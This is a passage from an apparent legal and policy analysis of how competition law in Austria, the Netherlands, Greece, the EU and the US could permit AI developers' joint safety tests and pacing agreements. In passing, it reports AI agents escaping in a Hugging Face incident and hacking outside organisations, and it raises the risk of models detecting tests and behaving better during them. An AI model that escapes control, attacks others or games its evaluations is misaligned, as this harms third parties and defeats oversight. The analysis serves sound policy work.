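The word "substantially" works in Austria because environmental law provides a way to measure benefits. Climate policy measures emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the EU has a target of climate neutrality by 2050. Emissions also have a price, because companies trade allowances. When ACM assessed the early closure of the Dutch coal plants, the power companies could dispute its assumptions, but both sides were arguing about the same quantities.

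AI safety has no such unit. In the invented example, the agreement passes if it lowers the probability of an accident by at least 0.3 percentage points. One expert may think six months of safety work lowers the probability from 5 per cent to 4, which makes the agreement worth €200 million against a cost of €60 million. Another may think it lowers the probability from 0.2 per cent to 0.1, which makes the agreement worth €20 million. The agreement passes on the first estimate and fails on the second, and the court has no record of past accidents to help it decide which is right. The damage *D* is just as uncertain.

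The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale, to take steps such as testing their models and reporting incidents. These duties would be a poor yardstick for a legislature because they do not specify how safe the models must be. The Act does set one precise threshold, presuming that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But that number measures how much computing went into a model, and a large model with good safeguards may be safer than a smaller one without any.

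The duties also set a minimum, because under BWB's guidelines companies can't count an improvement that merely fulfils a legal obligation. An agreement among developers to follow the AI Act would therefore not count as a contribution. Huijts points out that incidents during internal testing may fall outside the Act altogether. He adds that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is of limited use here, because an internal model is not part of a regulated service. There would therefore be no legal duties to measure a contribution against at the stage where a pacing agreement operates.

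The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, goes into more detail. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks to assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each signatory has to define risk levels for its models and explain which levels it accepts.

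This is closer to a yardstick, because a court could compare what a developer promised before the agreement with what it promised afterwards. If three developers all adopted the strictest of their three thresholds, two of them would have improved measurably. But each signatory sets its own levels, so one company's second level may be another's third. A developer that had set lax levels would also appear to contribute more than one that had been careful from the start. The comparison also works only for thresholds, since moving from one new model a year to one every two years does not change any risk level in the Code.

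Public testing might eventually produce a common measure. According to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist's report *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has access to most of the most advanced models and tests them. An agency that gave every model the same test could certify that an agreement had improved the results. The test would measure what a model can do or how often it misbehaves, but someone would still have to judge how much the improvement reduced the chance of a disaster.

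The legislature could avoid the weighing by listing the measures it accepts, such as a delay until an outside evaluator has finished specified tests. Companies and courts would then only have to check whether the agreed measure was on the list. But such a list would quickly become outdated. One of the antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce preferred guidance to an exemption because they feared that technological developments would make a statute's rules obsolete. Section 3 of the Austrian Act offers a partial remedy by letting ministers exempt categories of agreements by regulation, which they can change faster than parliament can amend a law.

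### The EU's own routes

Austria's clause works only for local agreements, because it otherwise conflicts with Article 101. The same conflict would leave a national AI clause with almost no effect, because the leading developers sell in every member state. An effective exemption has to come from the EU, which could follow one of three patterns.

The Commission could adopt a block exemption, which would bind every national authority and court. It may do so only for types of agreement that the Council has authorised. A 1971 Council regulation authorises exemptions for agreements on applying standards, on research and development, and on specialisation. The Commission could therefore try to exempt common safety tests as standards without asking the Council for new powers.

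Joint safety research can already fall under a block exemption. The Commission's 2023 regulation on research and development exempts joint research by competitors whose combined market share does not exceed 25 per cent. It does not cover agreements that generally limit the parties' output, or that restrict their freedom to do their own research in unrelated fields or after the joint project ends. Two developers could use it to study together how to detect deceptive behaviour in models, but not for a pacing agreement, which limits each developer's own work and involves no joint research.

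The Commission would need a new authorisation from the Council to adopt a block exemption for pacing agreements. It would then have to be confident that such agreements normally meet all four exemption conditions, because Article 101(3) applies the same conditions to whole categories as to single agreements. It could hardly be confident of that, because there is no pacing agreement to study.

The Council could also pass its own legislation under Article 103 of the treaty, the legal basis of Regulation 1/2003. It acts by qualified majority on a proposal from the Commission, after consulting the European Parliament. Article 103 allows the Council to set rules on how to apply the exemption conditions and, if need be, to define the scope of the cartel ban "in the various branches of the economy".

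The power over the exemption conditions might support an EU version of the deeming clause. A Council regulation could direct authorities and courts to count safety benefits to the public when they assess the fair share. But a regulation ranks below the treaty, which requires a fair share for consumers. The regulation would be safe if the Court of Justice accepted the wide meaning of "consumer" that Advocate General Emiliou proposed in 2025. If the Court limited the term to buyers of the product, it could annul the regulation or read it narrowly, and developers who had relied on it would lose its protection.

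The power to define the ban's scope looks more promising, since the Council could try to take safety agreements between AI developers out of the ban entirely. The obstacle is *Nouvelles Frontières*, a 1986 judgment on air fares, in which the Court reasoned that where the treaty was meant to remove an activity from the competition rules, it did so expressly, as with agriculture. The treaty contains no such exception for AI. A Council regulation exempting these agreements would therefore invite a challenge, and the legality of a pacing agreement that relied on it would be uncertain until the Court had ruled.

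Agriculture has the most generous rule of the three. Article 210a of Regulation 1308/2013, which the EU added in 2021, lifts the cartel ban for certain agreements among farmers or between farmers and other companies in the food chain. The agreement must aim to apply a sustainability standard higher than EU or national law requires, and its restrictions must be indispensable to that standard. The parties do not have to prove that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. They can ask the Commission for an opinion, which it must give within four months of a complete request. Authorities can still intervene, for instance if an agreement would exclude competition.

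This pattern would largely avoid the yardstick problem, because nobody would have to put a value on the benefit. The test is whether the standard is higher than the law requires and whether the restrictions are necessary to reach it. In an AI version, the AI Act would set the legal minimum. A release threshold with stricter safeguards than the Act's would fit well. A pacing agreement would fit only if a limit on the speed of development counted as a standard, and even then an authority could stop it for excluding competition.

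The EU can't simply copy the rule for AI, however. Under Article 42 of the treaty, the competition rules apply to agriculture only as far as the European Parliament and the Council decide. That provision exists because the treaty gives farm policy aims of its own, such as a fair standard of living for farmers. For AI, the legislature would have to rely on Article 103, with the doubts already described, or the member states would have to agree unanimously to change the treaty.

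If the EU legislature is willing to decide how fast AI may safely develop, it can directly require developers to keep to that speed, and they will not need an agreement. An exemption is useful mainly when legislators want developers to slow down but don't know enough to set the limits themselves. The Commission seems to be relying on the AI Act for now. Ekonomist reports that Regnier, asked about calls for a slowdown, said the Act was in force and the Commission had sent its first requests for information under it. He knew of no contact between Anthropic and the Commission about Amodei's proposal.

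### An American bill that covers slowdowns

The US Congress can amend American antitrust law, which consists of ordinary statutes, so it does not face the EU's problem. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have already proposed an exemption for AI in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which they introduced on 23 July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. According to Just Security, the bill builds on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats.

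The bill lists six "covered" risks. Each is the potential for AI to do one of the following:

- fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, through theft or distillation for example, in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantially help someone develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- disrupt critical infrastructure with serious effects on security or public health
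- substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, control or shut it down
- improve itself, or greatly help AI to do so, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or serves one of the four countries

This idea of safety is narrower than the Code of Practice's because it leaves out harmful manipulation, but it covers both dangers Amodei described.

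The bill protects two kinds of cooperation. Companies may exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, and they may agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI to reduce such a risk. For an agreement of the second kind, they must first send the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction, but they do not need its approval.

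A pacing agreement clearly belongs to the second kind. Just Security gives two milder examples. Companies might jointly give the government more than the 30 days it now has under a voluntary scheme to examine a new model before release. They might also release new models only to trusted partners at first, so that Chinese laboratories cannot distil them. Limited release works only if all developers with comparable models take part, and Just Security warns that courts could treat it as an output restriction that is illegal without further inquiry.

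The bill replaces the weighing of costs and benefits with a test of motive:

| | Illustrative clause | US bill |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' loss | The public benefit must outweigh it | Not considered |
| Size of the safety benefit | Substantial | No minimum |
| Need for the restriction | Indispensable | No separate test |
| Remaining competition | Required | Not required |
| Motive | Not tested | Reducing a covered risk, with at most an insubstantial part for other purposes |
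| Notice to the authorities | None | Before any agreed delay or limit |

The government can obtain an injunction against an agreement by showing that it is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. This solves the yardstick problem, because the government has to show only that the risks would rise, not by how much. It might, for example, block a pause that let a less careful developer take the lead.

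The motive test may be hard for companies to meet. They have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing a covered risk. But a pacing agreement would also save them a lot of money on training, and opposing lawyers would search their emails for signs that anyone had welcomed the savings. If the companies failed to prove their purpose, they would lose the exemption and could owe customers three times their losses. They would not know whether the exemption protected them until the end of a trial.

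Schnabel and Crane, who wrote the Just Security article, think the safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. Their view deserves some caution, because they work through the Law Reform Institute, which gave the senators' offices input on the bill and supports it. The list of forbidden conduct covers price fixing, market sharing, boycotts, monopolisation and exchanges of price or cost information. Its weak point is that it qualifies only the protection for sharing information, not the protection for agreed limits. The requirement of an exclusive safety purpose would catch open price fixing, but it would be less effective against developers who agreed to release a model only to "trusted" customers and left out companies that compete with their own products.

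The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) makes the bill seem stricter. It lists price fixing, market sharing, boycotts and monopolisation without that limitation, and it gives the notice requirement as covering "any coordinated action", whereas the bill requires notice only for agreed delays and limits.

The Justice Department could use the notice only to seek an injunction. The public could not obtain it under freedom of information law, so subscribers and smaller developers might not know that a pacing agreement existed. The bill also does not require the parties to admit other developers or to set an end date, so it does little to answer the objection that an exemption protects incumbents.

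The drafters widened the bill before introducing it. The same senators had proposed an earlier version on 13 July, ten days before they introduced the bill, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The text is in the Congressional Record (2026), in the same issue as *Senate Resolution 801*. The amendment protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate delays, but did not mention agreements to delay. That was close to the "narrow waiver" for conversations that Amodei later requested. The senators' bill also protects the agreements, but it covers AI that improves itself only if the self-improvement creates a "substantial" risk, whereas the amendment required only a "reasonable" one.

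Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defence legislation earlier in the year. A separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, has made no visible progress. The only Senate action listed is its introduction (AIP, 2026). The House bill has nine sponsors from both parties and went to the Judiciary Committee on the same day (U.S. House, 2026). FastDemocracy (2026) lists no later action.

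Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will have new majorities in both chambers after the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the House sponsors, the Democrat George Whitesides and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, now help to lead a new caucus on AI safety. Another sponsor, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is reworking a separate bill that would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. The exemption would protect developers only under American law, so a pacing agreement among them would still have to satisfy Article 101 in Europe.

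## Guidance and no-action letters for AI safety on the Dutch and Greek patterns

A competition authority can reassure developers without waiting for a legislature. The ACM could extend its policy rule to AI safety, the HCC can already issue a no-action letter about it, and the European Commission can give informal guidance on agreements that reach across the EU. Developers would get less protection than from a statute, but sooner, and the authority could fit its conditions to a particular plan.

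### Agreements to comply with the AI Act

ACM does not act against companies that agree to comply with a binding sustainability rule if the state does not, or cannot, fully enforce it. An AI version would cover agreements to comply with a binding safety rule, most obviously the AI Act's duties to test models with systemic risk and report serious incidents.

These duties are binding, but developers would struggle to show that nobody enforces them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. On 29 August its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information. Some of these concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models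 after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Euronews reports that by mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

The AI Act would also put ACM in an awkward position. ACM can judge for itself whether the Dutch state enforces its waste rules, but here it would have to conclude that the Commission can't enforce its own law, and the Commission could then take over the case.

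The developers' best argument rests on the word "fully". etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is still building secure environments in which to test advanced models itself. Until they are ready, it depends heavily on what developers report, so a developer that tests thoroughly bears costs that a careless rival can avoid with little risk of discovery. This argument would justify an agreement for a year or two, but not after the Commission can check the tests itself.

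It is also unclear whether the Act binds developers before they release a model. Huijts thinks that internal models and pre-market testing are generally outside its scope, but *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot rely on this. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the rules cover a model's life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a narrower view, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but will if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Act does not require a developer to prevent a model from escaping until one has already escaped.

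The table applies ACM's two conditions, a binding rule and a gap in enforcement, to seven possible agreements.

| Agreement | Is there a binding rule? | Would it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the required evaluations on new models sold in the EU | Yes | Probably, until the AI Office can check them itself |
| Report serious incidents to the AI Office by a common deadline | Yes, for the reporting | Probably, but not if developers also report to each other |
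| Admit outside evaluators | Doubtful, since the Code of Practice is voluntary | Doubtful |
| Test models that are for internal use only | Disputed | Not safely |
| Apply the Act's duties early to models released before August 2025 | Not during their transition period | No |
| Adopt safeguards stricter than the Act's | No | No |
| Limit the pace of development | No | No |

The agreements that fit the exception need the least protection, because a promise to obey the law hardly restricts competition. The exception would matter more if the developers added a penalty, such as refusing to buy computing power from any cloud company that serves developers who skip the required tests. That would be a boycott, and ACM would have to decide whether compliance could be achieved without it.

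Internal models are the largest gap. Holland & Knight reports that about 95 per cent of the agents that escaped in the Hugging Face incident ran an internal OpenAI research model. An agreement limited to models on sale would not have covered most of those agents.

### Can a severe accident take the place of pollution?

ACM also tolerates agreements that efficiently achieve an environmental goal, as long as consumers receive an appreciable and objective part of the benefits. A counterpart for AI might cover agreements that efficiently reduce the risk of a severe accident. ACM would have to add this category, but it could do so by amending its policy rule, without an act of parliament.

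Subscribers would probably receive an appreciable part of the benefits. In the invented example for the AI version of the Austrian clause, 1.5 million of a country's 9 million inhabitants subscribe to an AI model. They get a sixth of the benefit from the avoided damage, compared with the twentieth of the cleaner air that went to the stove buyers. The subscribers' share would grow as more people subscribed.

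The word "objective" is harder to apply, because AI safety has no agreed measure. An authority can partly avoid this problem by calculating how much an agreement would have to reduce the risk for its benefits to match its costs, and then asking whether any credible expert expects a smaller reduction.

Suppose common tests cost each of the 1.5 million subscribers €2, or €3 million in total, and an accident would cost the country €20 billion. The tests are worth their cost if they lower the probability of an accident by at least 0.015 percentage points (€3 million divided by €20 billion). The six-month delay in the earlier example cost €60 million, so it had to lower the probability by 0.3 points to be worthwhile. The sceptical expert expected it to achieve only 0.1 points. The tests would be worthwhile even if they achieved only 15 per cent of that smaller reduction, so an authority could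 approve them without deciding which expert was right about the risk.

This calculation treats €20 billion as the same loss whoever bears it, but losing two thirds of a year's income is much worse than losing a fifteenth. One standard economic formula accounts for this by giving a person who normally spends *w* euros a year and now spends *s* a well-being of −*w*²/*s*. A loss of *l* lowers well-being from −*w* to −*w*²/(*w* − *l*), which is a fall of *l* × *w*/(*w* − *l*). The loss therefore counts as its amount in euros multiplied by *w*/(*w* − *l*), a factor that grows with the size of the loss.

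Let *w* be €30,000. If the €20 billion falls evenly on 9 million people, each loses about €2,200 and the factor is 1.08, which changes little. If it falls on 1 million people, each loses €20,000 and the factor is 3. The delay then needs a reduction of only 0.1 points, and it narrowly passes on the sceptic's estimate. An authority that used such weights would have to publish them in advance, or applicants would choose whichever favoured their agreement. The formula also does not account for deaths.

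Weighing a small probability of a very large loss makes an agreement too easy to justify. If applicants claim that an accident would cost €10 trillion, lowering its probability by about one in 170,000 is enough to justify the delay, and no evidence could show that the reduction is smaller. An authority could guard against this by counting only dangers that tests or past incidents have demonstrated, capping the damage it will consider, and taking estimates only from people with no stake in the agreement.

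Some would appeal instead to the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. *Synthetic futures and competition law* explores whether this principle could guide competition authorities on technologies such as AI, but the harms it considers are harms to competition, so precaution could also count against a pacing agreement. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, told NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. That harm is also uncertain and may be hard to reverse. An authority that takes both the safety risk and the competition risk seriously has reason to prefer agreements it can end quickly.

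### An application for common safety tests

The following application to the Hellenic Competition Commission (HCC) is invented, but the preconditions, deadlines and grounds for withdrawal are those of the Greek procedure. The developers would apply for an ordinary no-action letter because the HCC's sandbox, though it covers technology, is for projects that primarily promote environmental goals.

Suppose three developers supply 70 per cent of the AI subscriptions sold in Greece. They agree that every new model will take the same tests before it goes on sale there and before it runs unattended on the developer's own network. An independent, non-profit test centre checks whether the model helps users make biological weapons, carries out cyberattacks or tries to leave its test environment. The tests take three weeks and cost €2 million per model. Each developer decides for itself what to do about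 the results and when to release the model.

The developers file the agreement, the test methods, a timetable and an estimate of how much of the cost will reach subscribers. They also file the results of a trial in which the centre tested one existing model from each of them. The trial found 14 dangerous behaviours, five of which the developers' own tests had missed. Those five are the best evidence that common tests bring a benefit that separate tests do not.

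They must also describe their corporate groups, which would take real developers some care because large technology companies hold stakes in their rivals. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI and that Amazon has a stake in Anthropic.

The application has to meet the three Greek preconditions. Preventing cyberattacks and biological weapons concerns public security, a recognised public interest. The legal question is new, because no Greek or EU authority or court is known to have examined such an agreement. Major importance to the national economy is harder to show. Greek banks, hospitals and shipping companies may depend on these models, but the developers have to show that the tests, and not only the models, matter to the economy.

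The President must then give a legal reason for not acting. He could find that the agreement falls outside the cartel ban because each developer remains free to run more tests, improve its models and choose its release date. The three-week wait weakens this argument because it delays every new model from companies with most of the market. If he regards the wait as a restriction, he can apply the exemption conditions. The five extra discoveries are the gain, and the subscribers share in it while paying very little. The wait is no longer than the tests take, and the developers still compete on price, quality and release dates.

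He could issue the letter on five conditions:

1. **Open entry.** Any developer may join on the same terms, for a fee in proportion to its revenue. No member has a veto over the tests. AI Central warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether a competitor's model passes it. The centre's own staff therefore design the tests, and members may only send comments, which the centre publishes.
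2. **No exchange of commercial plans.** Even a booking at the centre would tell rivals that a model is nearly finished. The centre therefore keeps bookings secret and sends results only to the developer concerned. Its staff may not discuss one member's work with another.
3. **An end date.** The letter expires after two years, and the developers must apply again if they want to continue. By then the AI Office may have tests of its own.
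4. **Publication.** The centre publishes its methods, its members and a summary of the results for each model. It does so only after release, so that the summary reveals no plans, and it leaves out details that would help an attacker.
5. **An outside technical opinion.** Experts with no financial ties to the members confirm, before the letter takes effect and again after a year, that the tests detect the dangers they are meant to detect.

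If the developers filed a complete application on 1 March 2027, the HCC would have to tell them by about the end of March whether it would examine the substance. Its staff would have until the end of June to make a recommendation, and the President would decide by about 20 July.

The President would have to write any monitoring into the letter. The centre could report every six months on how long the tests took, which developers it refused and how the tests had changed. The HCC should look closely if members started releasing models on the same dates, if a three-week wait grew to three months, or if members stopped running their own tests. In that last case, the common tests would have become the most that any member did, like the legal minimum in the car-emissions case.

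The President would have to withdraw the letter if he learned, for instance, that the centre had passed release dates between members. He might also have to do so if the AI Office made similar tests compulsory, because the developers would no longer need an agreement to run them. A third possible reason, peculiar to AI, is that researchers might discover that some models detect the tests and behave better during them. The safety gain in the letter's reasoning would then have disappeared, even though the agreement had not changed.

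The developers could limit the risk of fines after a withdrawal by writing into their agreement that it ends automatically when the letter does. Each developer could still send its models to the centre voluntarily, so the tests could continue.

### Who could judge the safety claim

Competition authorities can assess prices and market shares, but they do not have staff who can tell whether a test detects a dangerous model. They have faced similar gaps in expertise before. ACM relied on an energy institute to estimate the effects of closing the coal plants and on animal welfare experts to assess the Chicken of Tomorrow, then did the legal weighing itself.

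An AI version of that division of labour would work best if the outside experts answered narrow questions, because asking whether an agreement makes AI safer invites a general answer. They could instead say whether the tests would detect the danger the developers describe, whether each developer's separate tests would miss it, and whether the testing period is longer than necessary. The last two answers would help the authority decide whether the restriction is indispensable.

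The AI Office is the most obvious source of such an opinion. It can demand documents from developers and, if these are insufficient, evaluate a model itself. It can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Arab48 reports that Virkkunen also spoke of guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this takes. If the Commission published an evaluation period, a competition authority could compare it with the waiting period that developers had agreed on.

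There are two objections to the AI Office as certifier. First, it supervises the same companies and is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may not want to endorse their agreement. Developers may also not want to give it more evidence. Second, its parent, the Commission, also enforces competition law. If the AI Office approved an agreement on safety grounds, the Commission's competition department would find it harder to reach an independent view.

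The scientific panel could avoid part of this problem by giving a public opinion without taking part in the investigation. Private evaluators such as METR, which Amodei suggested for his embedded evaluators, know the models better than most officials. But they depend on developers for access, and an evaluator that relied on the agreement for its income could not certify it credibly. A competition authority might ask the panel for the opinion and let the evaluators supply the evidence.

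The AI Office could also make an agreement unnecessary. According to etailment, the Commission can require measures to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If it ordered every leading developer to run a particular test, none of them would have to persuade the others. Agreements remain useful for dangers the Act does not clearly cover and for tests the AI Office does not yet know how to design.

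### The Commission's guidance letters

A Greek letter would leave the developers exposed in the other member states, so they would do better to ask the Commission. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022) sets out the procedure. The Commission answers a request with a guidance letter that gives the facts and its main legal reasons, and it publishes the letter without business secrets. Before filing a request, companies may discuss it informally and in confidence with the Commission's competition department.

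A Commission guidance letter protects companies better against the Commission than a Greek letter does against the HCC. In principle, the Commission will not fine applicants for relying on its letter in good faith. Under *Schenker*, this promise also carries more legal weight than a national authority's, because the Commission has the power to find that the cartel ban does not apply.

The Commission's letter gives companies only limited protection. It creates no rights and does not bind national authorities or courts. The Commission may reopen the case if the facts, the case law, the markets or its own policy change, and it can impose a fine without first revoking the letter. Companies can withdraw a request, but the Commission may keep the information and use it in an investigation.

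The Commission issued no letters under the 2004 version of the Notice until the Covid-19 pandemic, when it cleared two projects in the health sector, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody's *A Turning Point for Sustainability Cooperation under Competition Law* (2025). It issued its first two letters under the 2022 Notice on 9 July 2025.

One letter went to APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk group. In December 2024 APM and other European operators had proposed to buy battery-electric vehicles for moving containers together. Most ports still used diesel vehicles, because electric ones cost more and chargers from different suppliers were not compatible. The operators wanted to pool part of their future demand and agree on minimum technical specifications. As Naydenova (2025), in *First Informal Guidance Letters On Sustainability-Related Agreements*, explains, the Commission had no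 concerns on three conditions:

- each operator remains free to buy equipment on its own
- the operators cap the volume they buy together, to protect suppliers
- they exchange sensitive information only as far as the project requires

The other letter concerned a group of car companies that wanted to jointly negotiate licences for patents on communication technologies that every connected car needs. Noerr's *Update on licensing negotiation groups* (2025) names the companies as BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Thyssenkrupp. The first three also appeared in the car-emissions decision, Mercedes-Benz under its old name, Daimler. The group had less than 15 per cent of the market for buying these licences. Its share of the car market was higher, but the licences are a small part of a car's cost. Other companies may join, patent owners may refuse to negotiate with the group or stop at any time,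 and the members exchange no commercially sensitive information.

According to *Is Coordination Between Competitors Sustainable Under EU Antitrust Law?* (Claude, Fearns and colleagues, 2025), the Commission found that the car group did not restrict competition by object and was unlikely to do so by effect. It also had no concerns about the ports project, provided the operators kept to the conditions. Neither letter therefore shows how the Commission would weigh a real loss to buyers against a benefit to everyone else. Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement* (2025) points out that both projects are open and voluntary and concern buying and negotiating with suppliers. A release threshold or a pacing agreement concerns what rivals sell, which is where the Commission is strictest.

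The letters are still good precedents for common tests. Like the port operators, developers could agree on minimum technical specifications and remain free to act on their own. The hypothetical test centre also meets the car group's conditions on open membership and sensitive information, but the developers' combined market share would be far higher than the group's.

Claude and colleagues contrast the letters with an opinion the Commission gave in the same month under the special rule for agriculture. French organic wine producers and their buyers had agreed on indicative prices that covered costs plus a profit of up to 20 per cent. The Commission accepted this because the agreement set standards above the legal minimum and any restriction of competition was indispensable to those standards. Rivals in most other industries could not expect a guidance letter for an agreement on prices, because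 no such rule covers them.

### Would the Commission accept a request about AI safety?

The Commission does not have to answer a request for guidance, and it considers only requests that fit its enforcement priorities. The request must raise a question that EU case law and published guidance have not settled. A public answer must also add legal certainty, in light of at least one of four factors: the economic importance of the goods or services, the relevance to the Commission's priorities or the Union's interest, the size of the investment, and how widely other companies might copy the agreement.

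An AI safety agreement between leading developers would do well on all four factors. Many people and companies use the models, the Commission is enforcing a law about their safety, developers invest enormous sums, and others would probably adopt similar terms. The Commission also seems to interpret its priorities generously, since the car group's letter connected patent negotiations with reducing carbon emissions.

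Novelty is harder to judge and depends on the agreement. Much of a testing agreement may not be novel enough, because the Commission's Guidelines already explain how it assesses technical standards. The new questions are whether the parties can test unreleased models without revealing their plans, and how far a body that works inside several rivals may compare them. A release threshold raises a clearer new question, since nobody has decided whether jointly waiting for safeguards is a standard or a limit on output. A pacing agreement is also new, but the Commission may think the car-emissions decision settled the main point. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The revised informal guidance regime brings little to the table if any* (2022) calls the criteria strict and notes that meeting them only allows parties to request a letter, without guaranteeing that they will get one.

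The Commission also rejects hypothetical questions. A plan need not be in operation, but it must have reached a sufficiently advanced stage, which Amodei's proposal has not. If developers worked out its limits, dates and checks among themselves, they might break the cartel ban before they had anything to submit. They could reduce the risk by using the informal contact while each developer is still preparing its own proposal, and by showing the Commission the joint draft before anyone agrees to it.

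Pending cases should not block a request. The Commission normally refuses if the Court of Justice is considering a similar question, or if the agreement is already the subject of proceedings before the Commission, a national authority or a court in a member state. The subscribers' lawsuit is not grounds for refusal because it is in California, nor is the AI Act investigation, because it concerns what the developers' agents did, not an agreement between the developers. The Commission might still prefer to finish that investigation first, which the Notice allows.

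A&L Goodbody names AI among the sectors in which companies could seek guidance next. That is realistic for common tests. For a pacing agreement, the Commission would have to state in writing that it does not object to rivals limiting technical development, and it has given no sign that it is willing to do so.

### Speed, reversibility and legal certainty

The table compares the three kinds of guidance with an EU regulation that exempts AI safety agreements.

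| | ACM policy rule and opinion | Greek letter | Commission guidance letter | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | An amendment to the rule, then an opinion on each plan | About four and a half months | Six to seven months so far, with no deadline | Probably years |
| Who can end it | ACM, by changing its policy | The HCC's President, who must do so in some cases | The Commission, if the public interest requires it | The legislature, or the Court of Justice |
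| Protection from fines | From ACM's | No written promise | From the Commission's, in principle | Full, within its terms |
| Effect in court | None | A court may consider it | A court may consider it | Binding |

Even the fastest form of guidance may be too slow for AI. If developers wanted to pause for six months after a serious incident, the Commission's letter could arrive after the pause had ended. Legislation is slower still, as the long preparation for reforming Regulation 1/2003 shows.

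An authority can also correct a mistake more easily than a legislature can. When nobody knows how much an agreement reduces risk, the authority can allow it for a limited time and look at the results. But developers may have built a test centre relying on a letter that ends early. An early end is tolerable for testing agreements, since the centre remains useful to each developer separately. A pacing agreement would be harder to unwind. If the letter lapsed halfway through a pause, developers could race to release everything they had held back, which might be more dangerous than a steady pace.

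A statute gives more certainty in court than a letter, but only if the legislature writes it precisely. Under a clause that requires a "substantial" contribution to safety, developers would learn only at the end of a lawsuit whether their agreement qualified. A letter gives them an answer about their own plan, but only from one authority.

Letters can also lead to a general rule. The German authority announced in June 2024 that it would tolerate the car companies' licensing group, and the Commission's letter followed about a year later. By October 2025, the Commission had proposed a safe harbour for all such groups, according to the law firm Skadden (2025). Authorities could do the same for common safety tests, using the first letters to learn which conditions work. However, the US Department of Justice criticised the letters on the licensing group, and it would have a more direct interest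 in guidance for AI developers because most of them are American.
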